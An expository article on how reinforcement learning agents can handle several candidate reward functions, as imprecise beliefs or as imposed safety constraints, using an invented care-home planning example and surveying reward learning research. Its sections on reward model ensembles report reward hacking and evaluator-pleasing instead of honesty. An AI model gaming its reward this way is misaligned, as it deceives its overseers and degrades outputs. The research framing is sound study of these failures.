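# Sets of candidate reward functions as imprecise beliefs or as imposed safety constraints

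## Why an agent may hold several candidate reward functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns to act by accumulating numerical rewards. Its designers express the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. In the textbook case, there is one reward function, and the agent looks for the policy that accumulates the most reward.

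Often, several reward functions fit everything the agent's teachers showed it but imply different actions in new situations. These functions make up the agent's candidate reward set. The agent can act cautiously with respect to the whole set instead of relying on one member. This caution might be a response to ignorance about the right reward or a safety rule that a designer imposed. The two are easy to confuse because the mathematics can look identical.

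### Expected return and the maximin rule

A policy earns a stream of rewards over time. To compare streams, theorists usually add the rewards up, shrinking later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and take the average over chance events. The result is the policy's expected return. For a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $r$ it is

$$R(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

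where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, stresses a simple property of this quantity: for a fixed policy it is linear in the reward. The return is a weighted sum of the reward numbers, and the weights depend only on how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Averaging two reward functions therefore averages the returns.

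With a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates, each policy has one expected return per candidate, and the agent needs some way to rank policies by a whole list of numbers. The maximin rule ranks them by the worst number on the list:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; R(\pi, r).$$

The best policy under this rule may have to randomise, which is never necessary with a single known reward. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions. One candidate reward function gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. An agent that always takes the same action may receive nothing, but an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin at each step receives an average of 0.5 per step, whichever candidate is right.

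### Where the candidates come from

An agent most commonly has several candidate reward functions because its user has not finished explaining what they want. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that people find it hard to turn "good" and "bad" into exact numbers, and a reward function needs a number for every state and action. People also confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, so a state can seem good merely because it leads to other good ones. Regan and Boutilier therefore ask easier questions, such as bound queries, which ask whether the reward for some state and action is at least $b$. A yes raises the lower bound on that reward, and a no lowers the upper bound. The reward functions consistent with all the answers make up the "feasible reward set". They show that a good policy, sometimes the optimal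 one, is often available while this set is still large, so elicitation can stop early and deliberately leave the agent with several candidates.

A second source is a person's behaviour, from which inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 and describes it as ill-posed, since many rewards yield the same observed behaviour. Ng and Russell picked the reward under which the expert's policy beats every alternative by a margin.

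More data does not always narrow the set of candidates. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an infinite amount of each common kind of data would still leave undetermined about the reward function. For example, no number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that induce exactly the same expert behaviour. The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. If all the remaining candidates have the same optimal policies, an agent that needs only an optimal policy can use any of them.

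The harm comes when the environment changes. Suppose that opening a window brings fresh air half the time and a draught half the time, and the data show only that the average reward for opening it is 2. Fresh air could be worth 4 and a draught 0, or the reverse. While the odds stay even, both candidates value opening the window equally. If the wind changes so that opening it always brings a draught, the first candidate values opening it at 0 and the second at 4. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the learned reward can take any value where the new environment's dynamics differ from the old. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the state that follows an action, and it is weaker for simpler reward functions.

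Researchers can also compute such sets. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far from optimal it may be. The feasible set contains the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. In one experiment, on a grid with twenty shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the recovered reward by 0.389. With twenty, the shortfall was 0.043. For a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled data, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

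Some ambiguity remains even so, because a reward function that assigns the same value to everything makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any amount of this kind of data. Kim and colleagues address this by adding constraints and then selecting one representative reward. They also acknowledge that the declared limits may be unknown in practice, in which case the engineer tunes them. Looser limits allow more reward functions into the set, so the contents of an inferred set already depend in part on someone's choices.

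### Reward splintering

The third source, and the one that matters most for safety, is model splintering. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has argued that labels such as "happiness" or "human being" pick out bundles of correlated features and not anything fundamental. Model splintering happens when the features in a bundle stop occurring together, so that the label no longer applies well. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century a stopped heart was a workable definition of death, since the other features of death accompanied it. A police AI trained on that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons.

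Reward splintering happens when features that agreed in an AI's training data, and so could each define its reward, stop agreeing. Armstrong's example is an AI whose job is to make people happy. After each interaction, the person clicks on "happy" or "disappointed", and the AI receives a reward of 1 or 0 accordingly. Later the AI begins to track whether people smile, goes back over its training data, and finds that smiles match the reward almost perfectly. It now has two candidate reward functions, one that rewards clicks on "happy" and one that rewards smiles. At this stage the choice between them matters little, because pursuing either brings about the other. They disagree only when the AI meets cases such as a smiling person who leaves before filling in the survey, or a bored one who clicks at random. The AI's own actions can also break the correlation, which Armstrong thinks calls for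 extra caution.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong adds that there can be far more candidates than people notice. His example is a classifier trained to distinguish images of a zero above another zero from images of a one above another one. Every curve and stroke of either digit could separate the two kinds of image, so there are hundreds of usable features, though people see only two, the top digit and the bottom digit. Which features are worth keeping separate depends on which ones stop occurring together in later data, and on human judgement about which ones matter.

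This ambiguity also arises in experiments with trained agents. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" reward nearly the same behaviour. They prove that if mazes that separate the two goals are rare enough in training, a policy can come within the training method's tolerance of the best score and still go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Their remedy is to find these mazes and train on them, which assumes a reliable reward signal is available there.

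Correct feedback alone is not enough either. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions, some about things its developers cannot observe. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead have learned to give whatever answers its evaluators would judge true, a goal that receives the same feedback in training as honesty.

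### A worked example: the care-home planner

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A developer trains a program to plan the days of care-home residents. In the training data, residents' reported comfort always matched their bodily comfort, so "raise reported comfort" and "raise bodily comfort" fit the data equally well. The two diverge when the program has to plan for a resident who is happiest in one armchair all day but has begun to develop pressure sores. Plan A leaves the resident in the chair. Plan B follows a strict routine of turning and exercise, which the resident dislikes. Plan C does some of each. The numbers are expected returns.

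| Plan | Reported comfort | Bodily comfort | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the planner must choose one plan outright, the maximin rule selects C, which guarantees 4.

The agent can do better by choosing at random, following A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. The expected score is $10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p$ for reported comfort and $8(1-p) = 8 - 8p$ for bodily comfort. The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $p = 3/8$. The expected score is then 5 under both rewards.

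No other mixture guarantees more, with or without C. The average of the two rewards is 5 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so it is at most 5 for any mixture, and the worse of the two rewards cannot exceed their average.

The guarantee applies only to the expected value. If the random choice selects plan A, the resident stays in the chair, and the plan is worth 0 if bodily comfort is the right reward, whereas plan C is always worth more than 0. The example also assumes that the planner learns nothing about which reward is right while carrying out the plan.

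The table also assumes that a point of reported comfort is comparable to a point of bodily comfort. Someone has to fix their relative scale before "worst" has a meaning, and behaviour cannot always determine it. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited error-free comparisons between courses of action can leave a reward function's scale undetermined. Doubling every bodily score doesn't change how each reward function ranks plans and mixtures, but it raises the probability that the maximin mixture plays A from 3/8 to 7/12.

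### Other ways to be cautious

Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative and prefer another cautious rule, minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret under a reward function is the gap between its return and the best return available under that function. For the planner, the best available scores are 10 on reported comfort and 8 on bodily comfort. Plan A has regrets of 0 and 8, plan B has 8 and 0, and plan C has 6 and 4. The best mixture under this rule uses A and B equally often, with a regret of 4 on each measure. It scores 6 on reported comfort and 4 on bodily comfort, so its guaranteed score is one point lower than maximin's.

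Armstrong suggests that when the candidate rewards diverge, the AI should ask its human overseers which one they meant, or maximise a conservative mixture that combines the candidates into a single reward. One such mixture is the sum of logarithms, $\log r_1 + \log r_2$, which falls without limit as either component approaches zero. If one candidate is "make humans happy" and the other is "make videos of happy humans", an AI that maximises this mixture will produce many videos and many happy humans. Another mixture is a smooth minimum, which approximates the lower of the two rewards.

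These mixtures are similar to the maximin rule but can give different results. If the table's scores stand for the outcomes of the plans, the logarithmic mixture rules out any chance of A, whose bodily score is 0, and ties B with C, since $2 \times 8 = 4 \times 4$. A reward equal to the minimum of the two scores gives 0 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. Randomising no longer helps under this reward, since the 3/8 mixture is worth only 1.25. The maximin rule averages each score over the lottery and then takes the minimum, whereas this reward takes the minimum for each outcome and then averages.

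Armstrong came to doubt that an agent should simply maximise the minimum over its candidate utilities. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he had imagined an agent that knows five things people care about and knows that they also care about 100 out of 1,000 others, without knowing which. If the agent maximises the expected value of the lowest item people care about, it spreads its effort widely and neglects nothing likely to matter. Its caution comes from an ordinary probability calculation, with the fragility of human values written into the goal. His later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), develops this into the objection that a minimum over candidate utilities ignores how likely each candidate is. If one essential variable is hidden among a trillion trillion possible ones, an agent maximising the minimum treats all of them as essential and will sacrifice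 almost anything to protect each. Armstrong argues that if there is a good reason to expect the minimum to work, one can put that reason into a probability-weighted mix of the candidates and get the benefit without the waste. He calls the argument "not fully proven".

The objection applies only if weights are available. In the care home, a planner that gives reported comfort more than half the weight chooses A, one that gives it less than half chooses B, and no weighting makes C the best plan. The two rewards never disagreed in training, so training provides no direct evidence for any particular weight.

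### Two readings of the set

The planner's two rewards can be read as a belief or as constraints. As a belief, they describe what the planner does and does not know about the true reward, perhaps through a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that together represent one imprecise belief. If they are constraints, they are requirements that a designer imposes on the planner's behaviour, as in a constrained decision process, where certain rewards must reach fixed minimum levels whatever the agent believes.

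Which reading is right affects what it is rational for the planner to do, including whether drawing lots between A and B is sensible or perverse. It also affects how the set should change if a nurse reports that the resident's sores are getting worse, and who is responsible for the set if the planner was cautious about the wrong two things.

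## The set as an imprecise belief about the true reward

If we read the set as a belief, one of the care-home planner's two candidate reward functions is the goal its developer had in mind, and the planner does not know which.

The best argument for this reading is how such sets are formed. A reward function stays in the set until evidence contradicts it. If a user confirms that some reward is at least 3, every candidate that puts it lower is removed because it is false, not because someone decided that the agent should stop caring about it. The reading also explains when the caution should end. If the developer tells the planner that bodily comfort was the goal all along, the planner no longer has a reason to protect reported comfort, and plan B is the best plan.

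A range of probabilities describes the planner's beliefs more accurately than a precise probability for each reward. The best plan switches between A and B at one half, so with precise probabilities a resident's care would depend on whether a guess came out at 0.51 or 0.49.

### From a set of rewards to a credal set

To turn the set into a belief, treat each candidate as a possible state of the world. In one state reported comfort is the right reward, and in the other bodily comfort is. A precise belief is then a probability distribution $q$ over the candidates, and a policy's value under that belief is

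$$\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} q(r)\, R(\pi, r) = R\Big(\pi, \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} q(r)\, r\Big).$$

The two sides are equal because expected return is linear in the reward. Any distribution over the candidates therefore ranks policies exactly as a single averaged reward function would.

Now suppose the credal set contains every distribution over the candidates, and the agent judges each policy by the distribution least favourable to it. For a finite set of candidates,

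$$\min_{q \in \Delta(\mathcal{R})} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} q(r)\, R(\pi, r) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} R(\pi, r),$$

where $\Delta(\mathcal{R})$ stands for all distributions over the set. An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, and the distribution that puts all its weight on the worst candidate reaches that number. So an agent that applies the maximin rule to a bare set of rewards behaves exactly like an agent with a vacuous credal set.

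Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that any set of distributions gives the same worst-case values as its closed convex hull, which is the set plus all mixtures of its members and all limit points. This is why theorists usually define credal sets as closed and convex. Adding averages of the planner's two candidate rewards to the set would therefore leave the worst-case values unchanged.

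Even the vacuous credal set, which does not rank the candidates, assigns probability zero to every reward function outside the candidate set. An agent with this belief is therefore certain that the true reward is one of the candidates, and it is wrong if the true reward is not in the set.

### Partial knowledge

A bare set cannot express the thought that one candidate is more likely than another, and a smaller credal set can. Let $q$ now be the probability that reported comfort is the right reward, and suppose the developer's experience with similar projects puts it somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Plan A is worth $10q$, which is at least 6. Plan B is worth $2q + 8(1-q) = 8 - 6q$, which could be as low as 2.6. Plan C is worth 4 throughout. If the planner follows A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the value is

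$$8 - 8p + (16p - 6)\,q.$$

When $p$ is above 3/8, this value rises with $q$, so the worst case is $q = 0.6$, where the value is $4.4 + 1.6p$. That is highest at $p = 1$, so the planner should choose plan A with certainty, which guarantees a value of at least 6.

At $p = 3/8$ the term in $q$ vanishes, so the mixture is worth 5 for every probability $q$. This mixture is the best policy for every interval with 1/2 in its interior, because no policy is worth more than 5 at $q = 1/2$, and changing $p$ in either direction lowers the value at one end of the interval.

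| Probability that reported comfort is right | Best policy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A with probability 3/8, otherwise B | 5 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | A with probability 3/8, otherwise B | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | A | 6 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | B | 5.6 |

The first two rows are a little strange because a planner that knows almost exactly how likely each reward is acts just like one that knows nothing about those likelihoods. With the narrow interval, though, the planner gains only 0.1 from the mixture, since choosing A outright would still guarantee 4.9. It gains much more with the full interval, where A guarantees nothing.

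Credal sets also answer part of Armstrong's complaint that a minimum over candidates ignores how likely each one is. The complaint holds for the vacuous credal set. But if the credal set caps the probability of a far-fetched candidate at one in a million, the worst distribution cannot give it more weight than that, and the agent will not sacrifice much to do well under it. Someone still has to justify the cap, though an upper bound requires less evidence than an exact probability.

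### The axioms behind the worst case

An agent with an imprecise belief need not choose by the worst case. The classic defence of doing so is a theorem in Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). They consider a person choosing between acts, each of which assigns a lottery over outcomes to every state of the world. Several of their conditions are standard: the person can rank all acts consistently, small changes in probability do not cause jumps in the ranking, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.

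One distinctive condition, certainty independence, requires that two acts keep their ranking when both are mixed with the same constant act, meaning an act whose result does not depend on the state. The other, uncertainty aversion, requires that a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that someone meets all the conditions exactly when they choose as if ranking acts by their lowest expected utility across a closed, convex set of probability distributions, with a single utility function.

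The Ellsberg paradox shows why uncertainty aversion appeals to people. In the version Kosoy uses, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People typically pay less for a $100 bet on red from the unknown urn than for the same bet on the known urn, and the same is true for black. No single probability of red explains this, because the two bets on the unknown urn would then be worth $100 in total to a buyer who values money linearly. An interval from $1/2 - t$ to $1/2 + t$ explains it, because each bet is then worth $100(1/2 - t)$, which is below $50. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on makes the chance of winning one half whatever the urn contains. The planner's mixture of A and B works the same way.

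The theorem does not fit the planner perfectly. Gilboa and Schmeidler's chooser knows how good each outcome is but is unsure which state will occur, whereas the planner knows what its plans will do but is unsure how good the results are. Applying the theorem requires treating "8 if bodily comfort is right" as an outcome with a known value, comparable with "8 if reported comfort is right", which raises the problem of relative scale again.

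A later theorem is closer to the planner's case. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, dispenses with states and considers only preferences between lotteries over outcomes. He gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of a set of utility functions $\mathcal{U}$ such that a person weakly prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $p'$ exactly when

$$\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_p[u] \;\geq\; \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u].$$

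In his interpretation, a conservative person has an unclear evaluation of the outcomes, so she acts as if she considered many expected-utility evaluations and took the worst. This is the maximin rule over candidate rewards, with no probabilities assigned to the candidates.

Both results describe patterns of choice that give up the full independence axiom. They are also "as if" results. They show that an agent can use an imprecise belief in this way without contradicting itself, but an agent that merely follows a designer's instruction could make the same choices.

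### Deciding what to ask

Practical work on reward elicitation depends on the fact that a belief can guide an agent's questions as well as its actions. Regan and Boutilier describe the feasible reward set as reflecting "current knowledge of the reward", and they treat this knowledge the same way whether it comes from an expert's initial bounds, a user's answers or observed behaviour.

They combine this belief with minimax regret instead of maximin. The user can also use the chosen policy's largest regret to decide when to stop answering questions, because once it is small enough, learning the reward more precisely cannot improve the policy much.

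Their method for choosing questions multiplies the remaining uncertainty about each reward by how often the current policy, or its strongest rival, would collect that reward, so there is no value in asking about a reward that neither policy would collect. They tested this on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the total width of the reward intervals was still 67.8% of its starting value. Always halving the widest interval instead cut the total to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

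In a second test, a program had to divide computing resources between two servers. The regret-based method asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action before regret fell almost to zero. When maximin policies were used to choose questions in the same way, the method asked about just over 68% of the combinations and performed worse. In the random problems, the regret-based questions also led to better worst-case values than the maximin-based ones, except very early on, although worst-case value is what maximin policies are meant to maximize.

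### Ignorance in agents that learn

Regan and Boutilier's agent learns about rewards by asking questions. Other theorists have given imprecise beliefs to agents that learn by acting, but those beliefs are about what will happen, not which reward is right.

Kosoy starts from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns from the results. In the ordinary version, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of results. Kosoy instead gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set, and the result on each round may come from any distribution in that set. The agent can learn each arm's credal set, but it never learns to predict which distribution in the set a result will come from.

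In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's doses every month. Two of the patient's three symptoms depend on the doses through formulas with a few unknown personal constants, which the doctor can gradually estimate. The third depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. The doctor should learn the constants and prepare for the worst on the third symptom. Kosoy's algorithm does this, and its performance is compared with the best worst-case result that a doctor who knew the credal sets could guarantee. The cumulative shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. This is a modest target, which Kosoy attributes to the weaker assumptions. In this framework, the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution only represents aversion to unquantifiable uncertainty.

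In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) find a similar choice in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI weighs every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Some of these programs eventually stop making predictions, so the probabilities they assign add up to less than one. The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent's belief then becomes a credal set containing every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures. They evaluate policies with a Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the lowest expected value across the credal set.

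If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two interpretations give the same values, because the worst possible future and death both give zero reward. Otherwise the values can differ, and what an agent is ignorant about can matter as much as how cautious it is. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but each time has an even chance of ending the predictions. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. On the death interpretation, always acting safely is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. On the ignorance interpretation, always taking the risk is worth 4/3, because even the worst future after the predictions stop gives 1 per step. Even a maximally pessimistic agent then takes the risk.

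Wyeth and Hutter also concede that viewing the belief as imprecise does not alone justify pessimism. One might instead look for a principled way to spread the missing probability. The same is true of beliefs about rewards. Reading the set as a belief explains why the planner has two candidates, but a further premise, such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, is needed to explain why the planner should prepare for the worse one.

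### Ensembles of learned reward models

The largest experimental test of these ideas comes from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, a failure researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. One remedy is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and distrust responses on which they disagree. The ensemble serves as a small set of candidate reward functions.

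In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. This model labelled the training comparisons, and in some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, and compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

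When the researchers had the language model write up to 12,500 responses and kept the one with the best combined score, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two pessimistic rules did not lead to overoptimisation with either kind of label, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. When the researchers instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

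The lowest-score rule differs slightly from the maximin rule. Like the minimum reward in the care-home example, it takes the lowest score for each response separately, which in effect allows a different reward model to be right about each response.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They assume a probability distribution over a response's reward and an adversary who can replace it with a worse one, at a cost that grows with the distance between the two. The resulting score is

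$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the adversary's costs. As $\beta$ grows, the score approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest reward. The variance rule is exact if the distribution is Gaussian.

If the planner gives its two rewards equal weight, the formula scores A and B at 5 each and C at 4 when $\beta$ is very large. At $\beta = 5$ the scores are about 2.8 for A, 4.1 for B and 4 for C, and when $\beta$ is near zero they are close to 0, 2 and 4. The best plan therefore changes with $\beta$ even though the planner's belief stays the same. Hahami and colleagues also start from a Bayesian approach and derive an optimistic version of the formula, in which uncertainty raises a response's score.

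They warn that the variance rule can be more pessimistic than any belief would justify. Plan A's two scores have a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so at $\beta = 1$ the rule values the plan at $5 - 12.5 = -7.5$, although neither reward puts it below 0. The variance estimate is also poor with only five reward models, with a typical error of about 71%. Their analysis is purely theoretical, and they stress that the score can be no more accurate than the distribution used to compute it.

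### When every member makes the same mistake

The main objection to ensembles is that reward models trained on the same data tend to share the same errors. When they do, their agreement is not evidence that they are right. The true reward is then outside the set, and the agent has given it probability zero.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained base models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models with different base models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, on both the summarisation and the dialogue task. This is the underdetermination that the belief reading predicts. Combining the models helped. On the summarisation task, ensembles with different base models produced summaries that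 beat the original model's 90% of the time, against 87.3% for ensembles with a shared base model and 85.3% for single reward models. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble generally worked less well than the other ways of combining the scores.

The ensembles nevertheless failed where their members agreed. Reinforcement learning against one ensemble pushed the share of answers in list format to roughly 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training comparisons had that format. Another ensemble doubled the length of summaries. A third, meant to reward factual accuracy, led to short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data but underestimate it far from that boundary, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong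 direction. Training the language model moves its responses into those regions.

One reply is that the members should differ more. The gain from using different base models partly supports this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that judges with related data, architectures and preference signals can share the errors that optimisation finds. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a test with evaluators from four different model families, one of which was the model being trained. The ensemble's reward kept rising, while accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first and then fell. The experiment averaged the four judgements, so it does not show that a worst-case rule would also have failed. Such a rule would have helped only if at least one evaluator had given low scores to the answers that exploited the others.

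Another reply is to keep the belief reading but measure ignorance differently. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use one reward model and train a second network to reproduce its internal features on typical responses. The second network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and they subtract these errors from the reward. This penalises unfamiliar responses even when several reward models would have given them similar scores. On grade-school mathematics problems, picking the best of 512 responses with the reward model alone gave 71.5% accuracy, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer responses. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 responses was 81.1%.

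On a set of harder reasoning tasks, very different from anything the second network had trained on, the reward model alone fell to 1.7%. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but the penalty alone reached 22.1%. So the measure of unfamiliarity still worked on these tasks, and adding the reward model to it made the results worse.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines two signals: disagreement within an ensemble of networks that estimate long-term value, and disagreement between simulated human annotators. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on small grid worlds and simulated robots. But Singha's argument relies on the assumption that the error in the reward is never large where both kinds of disagreement are small, and the objection is that it can be large there.

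Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that keeping a language model close to its starting point, so that it rarely reaches unfamiliar territory, is not always enough. In their example, the data cover a good option well but include only one comparison for a bad option, which happens to favour the bad one. Several standard training methods then learn a clearly inferior policy with a probability of at least about 10%, however much data there is on the good option. The pessimism has to depend on what the data cover, unlike a penalty for distance from the starting model.

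None of these methods helps if the feedback is mistaken. Suppose nurses rate the planner's work from daily notes that never mention pressure sores. Their ratings would favour plan A, and so would every reward model trained on them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting feedback through a model of what the evaluator believed had happened. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball and human evaluators, watching on video, sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball. If the developers know about this mistake, they can interpret the praise as approval of grasping rather than hovering.

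Lang and Forré show how to calculate which ways of valuing the agent's behaviour remain compatible with the feedback, given such a model. This gives the whole candidate set, whereas an ensemble contains only the few members that training happened to find. They also state that the set shrinks to a single member if the evaluator's beliefs about what they observe vary enough to cover every combination of relevant features that can occur. This condition fails in the care home, because notes that never mention sores reveal nothing about how much the nurses would mind them. The calculation would leave the value of avoiding sores open, so a cautious planner would have a reason to ask about it.

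## The set as a safety constraint imposed by the designer

The nurses may never answer the planner's question about pressure sores, or may answer it wrongly. To avoid relying on their answer, the developer could require every plan to provide a minimum of bodily comfort, whatever the planner believes about the true reward. On this reading, the set lists what the planner must protect, and a reward function can belong to it even if nobody thinks it might be the true reward.

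Some reward sets make sense only as safety constraints. In attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting an agent's side effects, the designer can generate the protected reward functions at random. Nobody assumes that any of these functions describes what the designer wants, but protecting them still makes the agent more careful.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. It has several reward functions, $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_n$. The designer makes $r_0$ the objective and gives each of the others a threshold $\theta_i$, the least expected return that a policy must achieve under it. The agent then solves

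$$\max_{\pi} \; R(\pi, r_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi, r_i) \geq \theta_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this form and draws on Eitan Altman's classic 1999 book on these problems. Engineers often put upper limits on costs instead of lower limits on rewards, which is equivalent with the signs reversed.

Suppose the care-home developer makes reported comfort the objective and requires bodily comfort of at least 4. If the planner follows A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, bodily comfort is $8 - 8p$, so $p$ can be at most 1/2. Reported comfort is $2 + 8p$, so the best choice is $p = 1/2$, which gives reported comfort of 6. Plan C also meets the threshold but gives only 4. If the developer raises the threshold to 6, the best $p$ falls to 1/4 and reported comfort falls to 4. No policy can meet a threshold of 9.

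The best policy may have to randomise. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. The planner has one constraint, and it mixes two plans. But the blog post points out that people may refuse to let an organisation decide at random how to treat them, because the organisation then struggles to explain its decisions. A planner that is not allowed to randomise has to settle for plan C.

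To turn a set of candidate reward functions into a constrained problem, someone has to decide which one the agent should maximise and how much of each of the others is enough, because the set specifies neither. The developer might set each threshold at a fixed number or at a baseline, such as the comfort residents would have if the program did nothing. Learning more about what residents want can inform these choices, but someone still has to make them.

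### Averages, probabilities and every moment

A threshold on expected return protects only the average. The table treats each plan's scores as its actual results. Under the half-and-half mixture, average bodily comfort is 4, but half the residents are left in their chairs with a score of 0. The developer could instead limit the probability of a bad result (a chance constraint) or forbid it outright.

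| Requirement for bodily comfort | Best policy | Average reported comfort | Chance of bodily comfort below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 on average | A or B, equally often | 6 | 1/2 |
| At least 4 with probability 0.9 | A one time in ten, otherwise C | 4.6 | 1/10 |
| At least 4 every time | C | 4 | 0 |

A policy can meet the chance constraint and still fail the constraint on the average. The policy in the second row has an average bodily comfort of only 3.6, so it would fail the requirement in the first row. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a well-chosen limit on expected cost can imply a limit on probability, but the two are not equivalent.

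*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which a limit on average damage allows much more damage in individual runs. An agent can keep going left, gaining one unit of reward and one of damage each time, or go right and stop. With a hard limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and stops, so the damage is always 5. With a limit of 5 on average damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. About one run in three then exceeds 5 units of damage, and about one in six reaches 10 or more.

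Even a limit on the total in every run can allow trouble along the way. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter requirement, that the accumulated cost stay within budget at every moment with probability one:

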